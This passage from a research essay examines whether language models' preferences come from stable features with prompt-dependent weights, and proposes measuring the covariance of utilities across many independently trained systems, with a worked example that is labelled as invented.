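Going from one unit to two therefore adds as much value as going from 100 to 200, so the values of identical units don't simply add up. The curve fits a feature-based utility with ln(N) as the feature. It is also smooth, so 100 and 101 units have nearly the same value, which would not happen if each outcome's value were drawn independently. The researchers left out cases where the curve fitted badly, so the pattern may be less general than the remaining cases suggest.

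Offering a model the lotteries M and N from the paperclips and forest example would test additivity directly. An additive agent is indifferent between them, so a consistent preference for either would reveal an interaction, and its strength could be compared with the effects of paperclips and forest alone. None of these studies reports such a test.

### Stable features or fresh answers?

A trained model may have lasting preferences built from a modest number of features, plus a residual. The agreement across languages and the probes' success on new topics favour this reading. Alternatively, the model may have no lasting preferences and produce a fresh answer to each prompt. The effects of wording and personas favour this second reading, as does the finding that preferred outcomes don't motivate better work.

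A combination fits the evidence better than either. The features could be fairly stable while the prompt affects how much weight each one gets:

u(x, p) = w(p)·φ(x) + ε(x, p)

Weights that vary with the prompt p would explain why a change of wording can switch Blumer and colleagues' features on or off, and why a probe trained on one persona partly works for another. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also suggests that the weights vary, since fixed weights would produce a single ranking.

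Even if the weights change with every prompt, the values of similar outcomes tend to change together. When Gilg and colleagues told a model that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese moved with the model's choices. An observer who doesn't know what prompt a system will receive should therefore expect the values of similar outcomes to be correlated. But Gallow and Tarsney also assume in their models that one utility function describes the system throughout a long task, and changing weights make that doubtful.

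### The missing measurement

To test independence directly, researchers would need to train many systems from scratch, varying whatever the observer is unsure about, such as the random seed, the training text and the human feedback. They would then measure each system's utilities for the same outcomes and put them on a common scale, with an average of zero and the same spread. With R systems, the covariance between outcomes x and y is

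C(x, y) = Σ [u_r(x) − ū(x)] · [u_r(y) − ū(y)] / (R − 1)

The sum runs over the systems, and ū(x) is the average utility of x across them. Subtracting that average removes preferences that all the systems share. If the values were independent with equal variances, the correlation would be close to zero for every pair of outcomes. Under a feature-based draw, the correlations would be higher for pairs with similar features.

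Errors in measuring utilities would look like a residual, because they affect each outcome separately. Measuring every utility twice, with different wordings and comparisons, solves this problem if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The covariance between the two measurements across systems then gives the true variance of an outcome's value.

We can then calculate the residual's share from pairs of outcomes that match on every listed feature but are otherwise unrelated. The listed features add the same amount to both values, so the correlation between the values is the share of variance those features explain, and the residual's share is the rest. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

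| Pair of outcomes | Correlation across systems |
|---|---|
| Unrelated in every respect | 0 |
| Same listed features, otherwise unrelated | 0.6 |
| Nearly identical descriptions | 0.9 |

In this example, the residual's share of the variance is 1 − 0.6, or 40%. Three-quarters of the residual (30% of the variance) is common to nearly identical outcomes, so it comes from features missing from the list. Only the remaining 10% of the variance is specific to individual outcomes, whereas an outcome-based draw assumes that all of the variance is.

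The measurement would need many systems. With 20 systems, the estimated correlation between two unrelated outcomes has a typical error of about 0.23, and reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 400 systems. A small sample can also make preferences look simpler than they are, because 19 patterns are always enough to describe every difference among 20 systems, even if each system's values for 500 outcomes are independent random numbers.

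Existing models are a poor substitute because they share training text, and several often come from the same developer. Training hundreds of small models would be cheaper than training hundreds of large ones, but Mazeika and colleagues found that small models have the least coherent preferences. Researchers could instead start from one large pretrained model and repeat only the later stages of training. That would show how those stages make values covary, but would not capture any covariance that comes from differences in the original training text.
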